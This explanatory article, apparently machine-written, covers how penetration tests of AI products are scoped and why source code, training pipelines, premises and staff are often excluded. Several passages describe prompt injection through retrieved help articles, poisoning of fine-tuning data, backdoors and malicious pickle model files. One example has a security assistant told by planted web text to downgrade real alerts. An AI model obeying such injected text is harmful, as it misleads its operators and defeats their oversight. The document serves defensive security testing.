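# What penetration tests of AI systems leave out: source code, training pipelines, premises and staff

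## What a penetration test of an AI system covers and how its scope is written

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system to show which weaknesses an attacker could use. The system's owner hires outside specialists or assigns its own staff, and both sides agree in writing on what the testers may attack. The testers then work as an intruder would. Companies now buy such tests for products that contain AI models, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that act through other software. The testers usually attack the finished product, meaning the chat window, the programming interface (API) behind it, and whatever the model can reach from there. They usually do not review the source code, attack the systems that train the model, enter the offices, or try to deceive the staff.

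Those limits come from contracts, not from the meaning of the term "penetration test". In a widely used definition from 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines a penetration test as one in which the assessors "mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around the protections of an application, a system or a whole network.

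A penetration test has four phases. During planning, the testers and the client's managers set goals and rules, and nobody touches the system. In the discovery phase, the testers collect names, addresses and software versions and compare them with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they found. A successful exploit proves that a weakness is real but often gives only partial access, so the testers return to discovery from their new position and look for the next step. The fourth phase, reporting, runs alongside the other three.

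Most penetration tests, as NIST describes them, look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. A forgotten test account may be harmless on its own but open a server that holds a password for another system. An exclusion therefore limits testing beyond the excluded item. If one step in a five-step chain passes through an excluded system, the testers cannot demonstrate the full chain, even though the other four steps are open to them.

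Official definitions also disagree on what testers get to see. NIST's online glossary collects seven definitions of *penetration testing* from different publications. In one, the assessors work with "all available documentation (e.g., system design, source code, manuals)", but a test without source code also fits a NIST definition.

### Red team exercises, code reviews and audits

A red team exercise is a test that pursues an attacker's goal by any permitted route, often without warning the defenders. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes". A penetration tester should report every way they find into a server, whereas a red team needs only one before moving on towards its goal. NIST says that covert testing, which senior management knows about but IT staff do not, is likewise meant to examine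 the damage an adversary could do, and leaves many vulnerabilities unfound. Deceiving staff fits naturally into a red team exercise. The guidance in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which myctrl.tools reproduces, mentions approaches by email, by telephone, in conversation and by looking over someone's shoulder.

In AI, these terms are used more loosely. "Red teaming" often means trying to make a model misbehave by writing clever prompts, with no wider goal and no defenders to surprise. *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange maintained by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), treats simulated attacks on the model as one part of AI red teaming and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. *AI Red Teaming Methodology* (version 1.1, October 2026), Ajayi's manual for the security company Hacken, uses "red teaming" in its title and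 "audit" for much the same work in its text. A buyer therefore learns little from a service's name and has to read its scope to know what will be tested.

In a source code review, people, tools or both examine a program's code for weaknesses. NIST distinguishes examination, in which assessors inspect and read, from testing, in which they run a system and compare what it does with what it should do. A reviewer can find a missing check in a refund function by reading the code, while a tester has to trigger the failure, which shows that it can happen in practice.

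The two can overlap, depending on how much the client reveals. Ajayi distinguishes three assessment models, which the parties must choose between before work begins:

- **Black-box:** the testers have only the interfaces that users or customers' programs have, and no knowledge of the internal design.
- **Grey-box:** they also receive the architecture, test accounts, logs, some of the configuration and limited access to source code.
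- **White-box:** they receive the source code, the prompts and policies that steer the model, the configuration of model and tools, and details of how data flows.

One NIST definition of an audit is an independent "review and examination of records and activities" to judge whether controls are adequate and whether people follow policy. If large refunds need a manager's approval, an auditor might ask to see that rule and the approvals for March, while a penetration tester would try to get a large refund without approval.

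### The parts of an AI system

The example used throughout is an invented online shop that runs a support assistant. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software checks the customer's login. It then searches a library of help articles and adds the relevant pages to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model writes a reply or a refund request, and ordinary code passes any request to the payment system.

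The model is open-weight, which means its developer published the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The shop runs its own copy. Every week the shop's engineers fine-tune that copy by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, in this case the latest customer tickets. The new version then replaces the old one.

devansh, in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a practitioner's guide to writing such contracts, divides an AI system into five layers: the model, the data pipelines, the integration with an application, autonomous agents, and infrastructure. With tools in the place of agents, the division fits the support assistant well.

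The *model* is the published weights as modified by weekly fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety behaviour the original developer trained into it, as devansh notes. It can also introduce a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger), or make the model memorise tickets and repeat them to strangers.

The *data pipeline* has two branches. The first supplies help articles to the model when it answers a question. Someone who can edit an article can attempt a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The effect lasts as long as the article stays in the library. The second branch supplies tickets for training the model. Someone who files tickets to alter the resulting model is attempting data poisoning. The effect appears in the model's weights days later, when the ticket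 may already be gone. This second branch is part of the training pipeline, which is the data, code, computers and storage used to produce a model, from data collection to the released weights.

The *application* is the chat page, the login, the API and the logs of past conversations. The *tools* are the functions the model can call, especially the one that issues refunds. The *infrastructure* is the cloud accounts, the servers, the storage for the weights and passwords, and the automated build system that deploys new code and models.

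A company that rents a model through another firm's API cannot attack the training pipeline or inspect the weights, because both belong to someone else. devansh describes the scope in that case as whatever the API exposes. The shop, by contrast, holds the weights, the tickets and the training code, so if a test leaves them out, the shop either chose to exclude them or forgot them.

### Where the exclusions stand in the contract

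The statement of work is the contract document that sets a penetration test's purpose, scope, timetable and deliverables. The scope is the written list of which systems testers may and may not touch and which methods they may and may not use. The rules of engagement set out the agreed methods, hours, contacts and conditions for stopping. These documents overlap in practice. NIST uses the term "assessment plan", and notes that some organisations use rules of engagement in addition to this plan and others use them instead of it.

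cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a chapter of samples in a public handbook for AI red teams, uses the example of a client that runs a customer support model. The aim in the sample statement of work is to assess the model's resistance to prompt injection, data leakage and plugin abuse. The scope allows attacks on three named addresses in the staging environment, a working copy that real customers never use, and excludes production. The sample rules of engagement include the sentence "Social engineering of staff is out of scope for this engagement." Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access or information, for example with a false email or phone call.

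devansh puts the same exclusion in the scope document itself. The template has nine sections, and the fifth, for components out of scope, offers as examples "physical security, social engineering of employees", along with production systems where only staging is under test, outside software providers and any forbidden types of attack.

Hacken's wording allows these methods if the client approves them. Ajayi writes that deceiving staff, testing premises and attacking the services of outside companies all "require explicit written authorization". The same requirement covers tests on production systems or real users, copying a model through its answers, destructive use of tools, and attacks that run up high costs. A client who wants staff tested therefore has to add a permission to Hacken's wording, whereas the handbook's sentence requires the client to remove a prohibition. If nobody changes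 the wording, the test leaves out social engineering in both cases.

NIST's template has several sections where limits can be written. The section on the test site names areas that the testers may not enter. A section on targets has an "exclude list" of individual systems that are off limits. The guide's example is a payroll database that the organisation considers too important for a particular kind of test. The section on execution lists allowed and forbidden activities, with a separate heading for non-technical ones. If physical testing is in scope, the testers carry a signed form to show to guards or police. According to the guide, prohibitions should be worded to leave "no room for interpretation".

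The handbook, the playbook and Hacken's manual all explicitly mention staff, and the playbook and the manual also mention premises. None of these clauses mentions source code or the training pipeline. The parties leave out source code by choosing a black-box test, and the training pipeline by listing only the addresses of the chat service as targets. A manager who reads the contract will therefore see that nobody tested the reception desk, but may well not notice that nobody tested the fine-tuning.

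Suppose the shop writes an ordinary contract for a grey-box test of its support assistant. The parts might stand as follows.

| Part of the system | Where the contract mentions it | What the testers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page and API | Scope, as targets | Attack the staging copy |
| Help articles and their search | Scope, as a target | Add hostile articles to the staging copy |
| Refund tool | Scope, with limits in the rules of engagement | Trigger refunds on test accounts |
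| Source code | Scope, through the choice of a grey-box test | Read the extracts that the shop provides |
| Tickets, fine-tuning, stored weights | Nowhere | Nothing without a new agreement |
| Support staff | Rules of engagement, as a prohibition | Nothing |
| Offices and server rooms | Rules of engagement, as a prohibition | Nothing |

Now suppose a tester finds that the chat API gives access to the store of customer tickets, which the next fine-tuning run will read. Writing a poisoned ticket there would show whether an outsider can change the model, but the contract neither permits nor forbids it. In such cases, NIST tells assessors to meet the client's contact person, and cph-sec advises testers to pause when in doubt and to record out-of-scope findings without exploiting them. The tester will therefore report the access but won't test whether it can be used to change the model unless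 the shop extends the contract.

The empty row is also a problem because the shop replaces its model every week, so within days of the final report customers are using a different model from the one tested. devansh lists testing only once, before launch, as a common scoping mistake when the owner fine-tunes the system weekly. The playbook's advice on the training pipeline is: "If you control any part of the model lifecycle, include that in scope." Its client questionnaire includes a question about whether testers may poison training data, which the client must at least answer.

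### How far practice differs

The exclusions are defaults, and plenty of respected guidance departs from them. NIST wrote in 2008 that "penetration testing often includes non-technical methods of attack." For example, a tester might get past locks and guards to connect to a network, steal equipment or install a device that records keystrokes. Another might telephone an employee, pose as the help desk and ask for a password. One of the guide's sample programmes ends with a step called "Penetration Test with Social Engineering", though NIST left instructions for carrying out such attacks out of the publication. The guide also dates from a time of office networks and dial-up modems, so its claim that tests often include these methods is weak evidence about contracts for AI products today.

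Source code is not always excluded either. The handbook that rules out social engineering of staff gives "Prompt fuzzing and code review allowed" as an example of approved methods. (Fuzzing means sending many varied or malformed inputs to see what breaks.) Hacken's clients can include source code in the test by choosing the white-box model.

Some commercial tests cover much more than the chat interface. Snyk, a software security company, sells an AI penetration test that covers five layers: the model's behaviour, the APIs and the code that coordinates them, integrations such as retrieval, controls on private data, and the surrounding development process and infrastructure, including build systems, servers and cloud. A tester with access to the shop's build system is close to reaching the weekly fine-tuning job. Training data is less certain to be included. Snyk asks clients for information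 about its sources "if applicable and in scope", so its inclusion is negotiable. Testing for all five layers takes four or nine days in total.

The *AI Testing Guide* (OWASP, 2025), a public catalogue of tests, has the broadest coverage. Version 1, released in November 2025, groups its test cases into application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The project's files list 32 tests, 14 of them for the application layer. The six infrastructure tests include ones for supply chain tampering, poisoning of fine-tuning and theft of the model during development. The model layer has a test for poisoned training sets, and the data layer has one for exposure of training data. Under this scheme, the support assistant's weekly fine-tuning would normally be in scope. None of the 32 test titles concerns offices or the deception of employees.

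The OWASP AI Exchange divides the system differently, with separate schemes for different kinds of product. For agents, a penetration test covers the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and the messages agents send each other. For retrieval systems, it covers file ingestion, the index, search, prompt assembly, and the answer. The support assistant needs both schemes, since it retrieves articles and issues refunds. Neither scheme has a layer for training, so a shop that followed both closely would examine every stage of handling a help article but would not examine how tickets are handled. The same chapter does list poisoning of the model during development as a threat to test for in predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. The Exchange also recommends combining AI tests with conventional ones and asks testers to report what they left untested.

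These documents are all templates, catalogues and service descriptions. They show which exclusions their writers expect and how far a test can go if a client wants more, but not how many signed contracts leave out any given area.

### Listing outcomes as well as systems

Most scopes, narrow or broad, list assets such as servers, addresses, accounts and databases. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that such a list is necessary but no longer enough, because an attacker can now make a system fail without breaking into anything on it.

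Their example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's networks for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up background and recommends how serious each alert is. The attacker has no password and no access to the centre's systems, but can put text on a web page that the assistant will later retrieve, telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant obeys, it downgrades a serious incident and no human looks at it. The intrusion goes unnoticed, but because the attacker stole no credentials and ran no code on any server, nothing happened by the usual measures of a penetration test.

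Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore define such a system as penetrated if an attacker, with capabilities specified in advance, can feasibly make the AI behave in a way that "violates one or more operational objectives". An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system must preserve even under attack. It has to be specific enough to test, such as a rule that nobody may close a high-severity incident without an analyst's confirmation. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague.

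The shop might write the objective that its support assistant issues no refund unless the order record shows grounds for one. A tester first confirms that the assistant refuses a groundless request under normal conditions. The tester then plants a help article stating that every complaint counts as grounds, repeats the request many times because a model's answers vary, and counts the refunds. Any refund obtained this way violates the objective, and the count shows how often the attack succeeds. If the scope only listed assets, such a refund would be hard to classify as a failure, because the payment system worked, the assistant had permission to use it, and nobody bypassed a login.

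The definition also excludes failures that no attacker caused. If the assistant grants a groundless refund to an honest but confused customer, the shop has a quality problem, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not call it penetration. They also allow for intermediate results, where an attack may succeed only under particular settings or may shift the assistant's behaviour without yet breaking the objective.

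The proposal affects what a test excludes because the scope has to state which ways of influencing the model testers may use, as well as which systems they may attack. It must say whether they may inject prompts, alter retrieved documents, create artificial tickets, poison test data or set off tool calls. An objective about refunds does not limit testers to a particular route. Any customer of the shop can file a ticket, and tickets feed the fine-tuning, so an outsider with no special access could conceivably cause a bad refund through training. Whoever writes the scope then has to permit or refuse that test, and the row that said "Nowhere" in the table above would need an entry.

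How much this would improve real tests is unknown. Allahbakhsh and colleagues support the proposal with definitions, a procedure and the worked example, but they don't compare contracts written in the two ways. Objectives are also harder to write than lists of addresses, and a client who forgets one still leaves a gap in the test. The paper rightly keeps the list of assets, because objectives about behaviour can't replace it. An intruder who copies the support assistant's weights doesn't change how it answers customers or pays refunds, so the shop has to name the stored weights as a target if it wants testers to try stealing them.

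## Why testers and clients limit the scope

Clients and testers narrow a penetration test for five practical reasons. The client may have no authority to permit an attack on part of the system. The test lasts only a few days. Attacks can damage their targets. A tester who can break into a server may not be able to talk their way past a receptionist. The people paying for the test may not be responsible for fixing the problems it finds. Each reason explains some exclusions much better than others.

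### Consent and computer misuse law

Consent makes a penetration test legal. Under the United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with the intention of gaining access they know is unauthorised to a program or data. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The person need not have a particular computer or file in mind, so searching a network to see what is there can also be an offence.

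Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, "access" includes using, copying, moving, altering and displaying data. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent therefore covers a particular kind of access by a particular person. If the online shop lets a testing firm send hostile messages to the staging copy of its support assistant, that does not permit the firm to copy the fine-tuned weights. A tester who copied them anyway would find it hard to claim that they didn't know the copying was unauthorised, because the contract lists what the shop agreed to.

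The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also depends on authorisation. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, states that to win a civil claim for this kind of intrusion, a company must prove that someone intentionally accessed a protected computer "without authorization or exceeding authorized access", obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Protected computers include any used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers both the shop's servers and its cloud host's.

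The opinion recounts a 2016 case that matters for tests of rented systems. A company called Power Ventures showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page and, with its users' agreement, had promotional messages sent through Facebook. Power Ventures carried on after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, and the court held it liable despite the users' consent. A cloud customer is in a similar position to those users, because it can invite testers into its own account but can't overrule the host about the host's own machines.

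The 2026 decision did not loosen that rule. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon's site for the user, and Amazon had told the company to keep the assistant out. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, a lower court sided with Amazon in March because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court vacated that order on 4 August on a different point. The judges found that, on the facts before them, the customer was accessing Amazon's computers and the assistant was the customer's tool, so Perplexity itself had probably not accessed them. They did not need to decide whose permission counted. This reasoning does not help testers who direct an AI agent to attack a server, because they are the ones using the tool.

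Testers still need consent even when prosecutors have been told not to bring charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but an analysis on Mondaq notes that the policy does not affect civil claims. In December 2026 the British government promised a legal defence for companies that test other organisations' security. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan does not specify who would qualify. In May, The Record had quoted Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, who called the proposal "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

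### Limits set by cloud hosts and model vendors

According to NIST, when someone else owns part of a client's network, that owner usually has to consent to the test in writing as well. Some large cloud hosts instead publish standing rules for all their customers.

Microsoft has not required advance approval for tests on Azure, its cloud, since June 2017. Customers may test what they own there. Outside testers need written authorisation from the resource's owner, which Microsoft does not grant on a customer's behalf. Microsoft prohibits some actions even if the customer authorises them, including denial-of-service tests (which try to make a service unavailable), phishing Microsoft's employees, and using Azure to phish anyone else. Testers also may not use other people's passwords, even publicly leaked ones, which a real intruder would try early.

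Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* also cover its generative AI services, including Copilot. They encourage testers to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, but forbid extracting training data, model weights or training code. A company that rents a model under these rules can have testers try to make the model misbehave, but not try to steal it or find out how Microsoft trained it. The clause does not specify whose models it protects, so a company that keeps its own fine-tuned weights on Azure should ask Microsoft before testers try to copy them.

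Other services are stricter. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a contact-centre service called Connect Customer. Its *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* prohibit all penetration tests by customers because of the "inherent risk of damage". Customers may run load tests, which send heavy traffic to see whether the service copes, but only at night and with approval at least two weeks ahead, and they are liable for any harm. The rules can differ even within one brand. Customers of Azure in China must request approval for a penetration test at least seven days in advance.

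The vendor of a rented model also does part of the security work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide first published by the assessment firm Schellman, notes that established vendors secure their own API endpoints and external networks. The client still has to protect its access keys and check how its application handles the model's answers. For clients who fine-tune or train a model themselves, Schellman advises thoroughly evaluating the training data and possible data leaks.

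The shop can authorise tests of its own refund code, tickets and fine-tuning jobs. If it rents the servers, the host's rules still apply to those machines. The need for outside permission is a good reason to leave out a vendor's training pipeline, but not a client's own.

### The days available

Snyk's *AI/LLM Penetration Testing Service Description* gives a timetable for a single agent or a small group of agents, which would suit the support assistant. It allows four or nine days of testing, or 0.8 or 1.8 days for each of the five layers if divided evenly. Kickoff, design review, final presentation and retest add two and a half days, for a total of six and a half or eleven and a half days.

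If the shop wants a code review within the same *T* days of testing, and the review takes *d* days, each of the five layers keeps (*T* − *d*) / 5 days. The table shows a two-day review, a length chosen only for illustration, and a review that gets as much time as each layer.

| Arrangement | Days per layer in a four-day test | Days per layer in a nine-day test |
|---|---|---|
| No separate code review | 0.8 | 1.8 |
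| Code review as an equal sixth share | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Two-day code review | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The two-day review would cut the time for everything else by half in the short test and by a little over a fifth in the long test. If the shop wanted to keep the full time for each layer, it would have to drop two and a half layers from the short test and about one from the long test.

This arithmetic somewhat overstates what is lost when code review takes time from testing. Testers do not divide their days evenly, and code can save them time. A tester who reads the refund function may see at once that it never checks the order record, while one without the code might spend an afternoon on failed attempts. NIST also considers tests less likely than examinations to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, so an hour of testing is not always more productive than the hour of review that replaces it.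 A separate code review would leave the testing time intact, but the shop would probably pay for a second kickoff and presentation of results.

Limited time makes the training pipeline particularly hard to test. If a test runs from Monday to Thursday and the shop's weekly training job starts on Friday, the testers can plant a poisoned ticket in a copy of the system but will leave before the job trains a model on it. A nine-day test would span at least one weekly run, though it might leave little time to examine the result. The shop could also start a run early for the testers.

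NIST's testing guide acknowledges that tests often have a narrow scope because time is short, while attackers "can take whatever time they need". When a client lacks the resources for everything it planned, the guide suggests finding more or reducing the scope. It also suggests that one penetration test a year may be enough, given the cost and the possible impact. An organization that tested once a year and released a retrained model every week would test about one version in 52. A lack of time can justify postponing the test of a component, but not leaving it out permanently.

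### The risk of damage

Testers attack real systems with real exploits and sometimes break the systems. Experienced testers can reduce this risk, but according to NIST "it can never be fully eliminated". Any direct contact with a system can make it stop unexpectedly, and a successful attack may expose customers' personal data to the testers.

NIST describes several ways to reduce the risk. Testers can work outside business hours, stop before a step that would cause damage, or attack a copy of the system filled with invented data. A copy usually differs from the live system in some details, so it may lack a weakness that the live system has. The shop's staging environment, for example, might use an old version of the refund tool. NIST also warns that an organisation may learn too little about its security because it fears disrupting its systems.

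The argument that testing could cause damage is weakest for source code. Reading code doesn't crash anything, and NIST finds that examinations typically have no effect on the systems. There is a smaller risk that outsiders who receive the code might leak or lose it, so NIST recommends vetting outside assessors and binding them to confidentiality.

The risk of damage is a much better reason for leaving out the live training pipeline, because a poisoning test there could alter the model that customers will soon use. Testing a separate copy of the pipeline removes most of that risk. Staff who fall for a fake email in a test may be embarrassed, so NIST asks testers to use the results to improve security and not to single anyone out.

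### Different skills

NIST lists the baseline skills for different kinds of tests. A penetration tester needs extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of weaknesses and exploits, and techniques for avoiding detection. For social engineering, NIST lists the "ability to influence and persuade people" and the ability to stay composed under pressure. One person may have both sets of skills, but a client can't assume that a given tester does.

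Much of the training pipeline consists of cloud accounts, storage and build systems, which ordinary testers know well, but judging whether a poisoned ticket has changed a model takes someone who understands training. NIST describes a similar problem with industrial control systems, whose unusual components a traditional assessor may be unable to test safely or adequately. Its solution is to add a specialist to the team and involve that person in the planning. NIST also lists programming among the skills assessors should have, so a client could reasonably expect a testing team to read some source code.

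A team's lack of skills is a reason to hire another team or enlarge the first, but it doesn't affect whether an area needs testing.

### Who has to fix the weakness

Lenny Zeltser writes in *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* that many tests cover only web applications or only network services because different teams maintain them. The money also comes from different budgets, and different people take the blame for what the testers find. A scope that is too wide or too vague can raise the cost and put careers at risk.

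Such divisions can be hard to apply. Zeltser considers a test that excludes web applications, in which the tester finds a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, that would let an attacker run commands on the server. The flaw could count as a web problem, because PHP runs the website, or as a server problem, because PHP is installed on the server. Zeltser suggests that one way to decide is to ask whether the client is responsible for patching the flaw. If so, it is in scope.

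Zeltser concedes that this answer is not satisfying. When the client is not responsible, testers can still explain the weakness and urge that someone in the organisation look at it. Zeltser cites another tester who reports every problem they find, in scope or not.

Zeltser's patching test helps testers decide whom to tell about a flaw in the support assistant, but it is a poor guide to what could hurt the shop. If the web team pays for the work, a flaw in the chat page is in scope, but the team could leave out a poisoned ticket because that belongs to the engineers who run the fine-tuning. The published model might also readily obey instructions hidden in help articles. Nobody at the shop wrote that model, and its developer may never change it, so under the test this weakness may fall outside every team's scope. Yet the shop could limit the harm with a check in its refund code.

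Zeltser objects mainly that such boundaries are artificial. Many tests fail to imitate a typical attacker because the scope follows the client's internal divisions, which attackers have no reason to respect. Zeltser wants clients to combine the work into one engagement, even if two teams have to cooperate and pool their budgets. Pooling is essential because a combined test that lasts only as long as one team's test would give each part of the system half the attention. Two teams that can each pay for four days of testing can buy eight together, or slightly more if they share one kickoff and one presentation.

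The objection is persuasive for boundaries within one company, because a senior manager can remove them. It is weaker for a hosting provider's machines or a vendor's model, because cooperation within the company doesn't give it the right to attack them.

### Buyers who want a clean report

A client may also keep the scope narrow to get a report with few findings. According to Schellman's guide for the Cloud Security Alliance, most people asked for their goals first answer that they need to satisfy a request for a test report. The request often comes from the client's own customers. Snyk, for instance, supplies a letter confirming that the test took place and that the client's fixes work. Unless such a letter also lists the exclusions, a reader can't tell whether the testers examined the training pipeline, so a client who expects problems there has a reason to exclude it.

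The charge is plausible, but Schellman's remark is weak evidence for it. The firm sells assessments and gives no figures to support the remark. Clients who want a report don't necessarily want one without findings, and those in a hurry may accept the seller's standard scope.

Narrow tests also have legitimate uses. NIST notes that some assessments only verify that a security control meets its requirements. Suppose the shop has just added a rule that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval. A one-day test of only that rule would be a sensible purchase. The test would mislead customers only if the shop then told them that testers had found its AI system secure.

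An outsider can rarely see a buyer's motives but can check whether the stated reason fits the area left out. For example, if a shop excludes source code because testing might cause damage, the reason does not apply. The table below rates the five reasons for the shop. "Strong" means the reason alone could justify leaving the area out of an ordinary test. "Weak" means the reason applies only slightly or a modest change in the plan would deal with it.

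| Reason | Source code | Training pipeline | Premises | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Absent for the shop's own code | Absent for its own data and training jobs; strong for a vendor's | Strong for a host's data centre or a landlord's areas; weak for its own offices | Weak for its own employees; strong for another company's |
| Time | Strong in a four-day test; weak in a longer one | Strong if no training run falls within the test; otherwise weak | Weak: a second team can work in parallel | Weak: false emails can go out while other tests run |
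| Damage | Weak: outsiders might leak the code | Strong on the live pipeline; weak on a copy | Weak: guards can verify the testers' papers | Weak: testers can report results without names |
| Skills | Weak: testers should know programming | Weak: one specialist can join the team | Strong: getting past locks and guards is a separate trade | Strong: persuasion is a separate skill |
| Ownership of the fix | Weak: the shop's developers can fix it | Weak: another team in the same company | Strong if a landlord controls the locks; otherwise weak | Weak: the shop trains its own staff |

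## Source code review

Lack of time is the best reason to leave the shop's own code out of a penetration test. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what a review would find that a test would miss, and on how long a review takes now that AI models can read code.

### How reviewers work through an AI application

Developers change code daily, so before the review begins the shop picks one commit (a saved state of the code with its own identifier) for everyone to work from. Reviewers also need the dependency list, which names the outside libraries the program uses and their exact versions. For an AI application, they also need the tool definitions, which describe the functions the model can call and the values it can pass to them, and the prompts. Some teams keep prompts in a database rather than with the code, and reviewers who don't ask for them will miss the program's main instructions.

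A source code review should also cover the scripts that build and release the software. GitHub Security Lab (2024) found unsafe scripts in the repository of Gradio, an open-source library for building web pages around machine-learning models. An outsider who proposed a code change or commented on one could use these scripts to run untrusted code, steal secret tokens and gain write access to the repository.

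The second step is a threat model, a written account of what an attacker might want and where they could get in. It gives the reviewers specific questions to answer. *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes questions such as whether attackers could take arbitrary files from a user's server or get past its login. For the support assistant, reviewers might ask whether a customer can get a refund on somebody else's order, or whether text in a help article can trigger a refund.

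Next, static analysis tools examine the code without running it and flag known dangerous patterns, such as a database query that includes whatever a customer typed. Other automated tools compare the dependency list with databases of known flaws or search for passwords that developers left in the code. Trail of Bits' record of the audit, *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024), lists several such findings, including secrets in a repository and build scripts that used outside components without specifying exact versions.

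Tools are better at spotting a faulty line than a faulty design. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, note that design flaws and coding errors occur about equally often, so reviewers also trace data by hand. They start wherever untrusted data enters the program and follow it to any point where it could do harm. In an AI application, they must also treat the model's output as untrusted, because anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to influence the output. In the support assistant, one path runs from a help article through the model to a refund request, then through the refund function to the payment system. Reviewers look along this path for checks written in ordinary code, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

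In *AI/ML Security and Safety*, a description of its services, Trail of Bits promises that its reviewers will report a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding, and will retest once the client has made repairs.

### A refund limit and a misconfigured server

Suppose the support assistant's prompt contains the rule "Never refund more than £50 without a manager's approval", and the refund tool runs this code:

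```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    payments.refund(order.card, amount)
```

The function finds the order and pays out whatever amount the model specifies, without comparing it with £50 or checking for an approval. A reviewer reading the prompt alongside the function could notice this within minutes, and would then only need to confirm that the payment system doesn't apply the limit itself.

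A tester who has only the chat window sees an assistant that declines to refund £400. To show that the refund limit isn't enforced, the tester has to find wording that gets the model to break its rule. If each attempt works independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, the tester has a 39 per cent chance of finding the flaw in 50 attempts and needs 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, a 95 per cent chance takes 2,995 attempts. A tester who stops after an afternoon may report that the limit held, even though thousands of customers talk to the assistant every week.

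The tester's attempts provide an estimate of how often the model breaks the rule, which the reviewer can't get from the code. That estimate helps the shop decide how urgent the repair is. Either way, the developers make the same repair by adding the missing comparison to the function.

Testing a live system can be better than source code review at finding a misconfigured server. Gradio's users can share a page running on their own computer through a public link, and the Gradio team's servers set up the connection. Trail of Bits found that nginx, a program that directs web requests to other programs, was misconfigured on one of these servers. Anyone who visited 2376.gradio.app reached port 2376 on the server, where Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, accepted commands. The auditors used Docker to take full control of the server. An attacker could have rerouted all the shared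 traffic through their own machine and recorded users' uploaded files and chatbot conversations.

A reviewer given only the Gradio library would have missed this, because the fault was in a server's settings, not the library's code. Many teams store server settings alongside their code, where reviewers can read them. But an engineer may have changed the live server by hand, and testers can only find out how it responds by sending it requests.

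### Model files that run code

An AI application also loads model files, and files in some formats can run commands. Python programs have long saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, which a program follows when it opens the file. Those instructions can call other functions, so whoever wrote the file can run commands on the machine that loads it, before the model is used.

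Reviewers search the code for every place that loads a model, then find out where each file comes from and who could replace it. The usual fix is to switch to a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. Developers who can't avoid pickle can scan the files before loading them. Trail of Bits added a scanner to its tool Fickling that accepts only items on an allowlist. This is safer than blocking a list of forbidden functions, because an attacker would only have to find a dangerous function missing from that list.

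A tester at the chat window is unlikely to discover any of this, since a model loaded from a file containing malicious code can still answer customers normally. The review can show that the shop's loading code is unsafe, but finding out whether an intruder could get into the storage that holds the weights requires a test of the training pipeline.

### What comparison studies found

Several research teams have applied both penetration testing and either code review or static analysis to the same programs. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) studied nine versions of the same small website, each built in 30 hours by a different professional team for an earlier programming contest. Finifter read all nine programs, 21,169 lines in total, in about 26 hours and confirmed each suspected flaw by building an exploit. The researchers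 then ran Burp Suite, an automated tool that attacks a running website without seeing its code, and checked its results by hand.

The review found 71 flaws and the tool found 39, with only 19 in common, for a total of 91 distinct flaws. Almost all of the 19 were in one program, which had no protection against cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

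| Programs | Review only | Tool only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 52 | 20 | 19 | 91 |
| The program without scripting protection | 12 | 3 | 18 | 33 |
| The other eight | 40 | 17 | 1 | 58 |

In eight of the nine programs, the two methods found only one flaw in common. Seven programs stored passwords insecurely, and the tool missed all of them because password storage isn't visible from outside a site. The review was also better at finding ways around logins and permissions, such as the missing refund check. The tool found more cases of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

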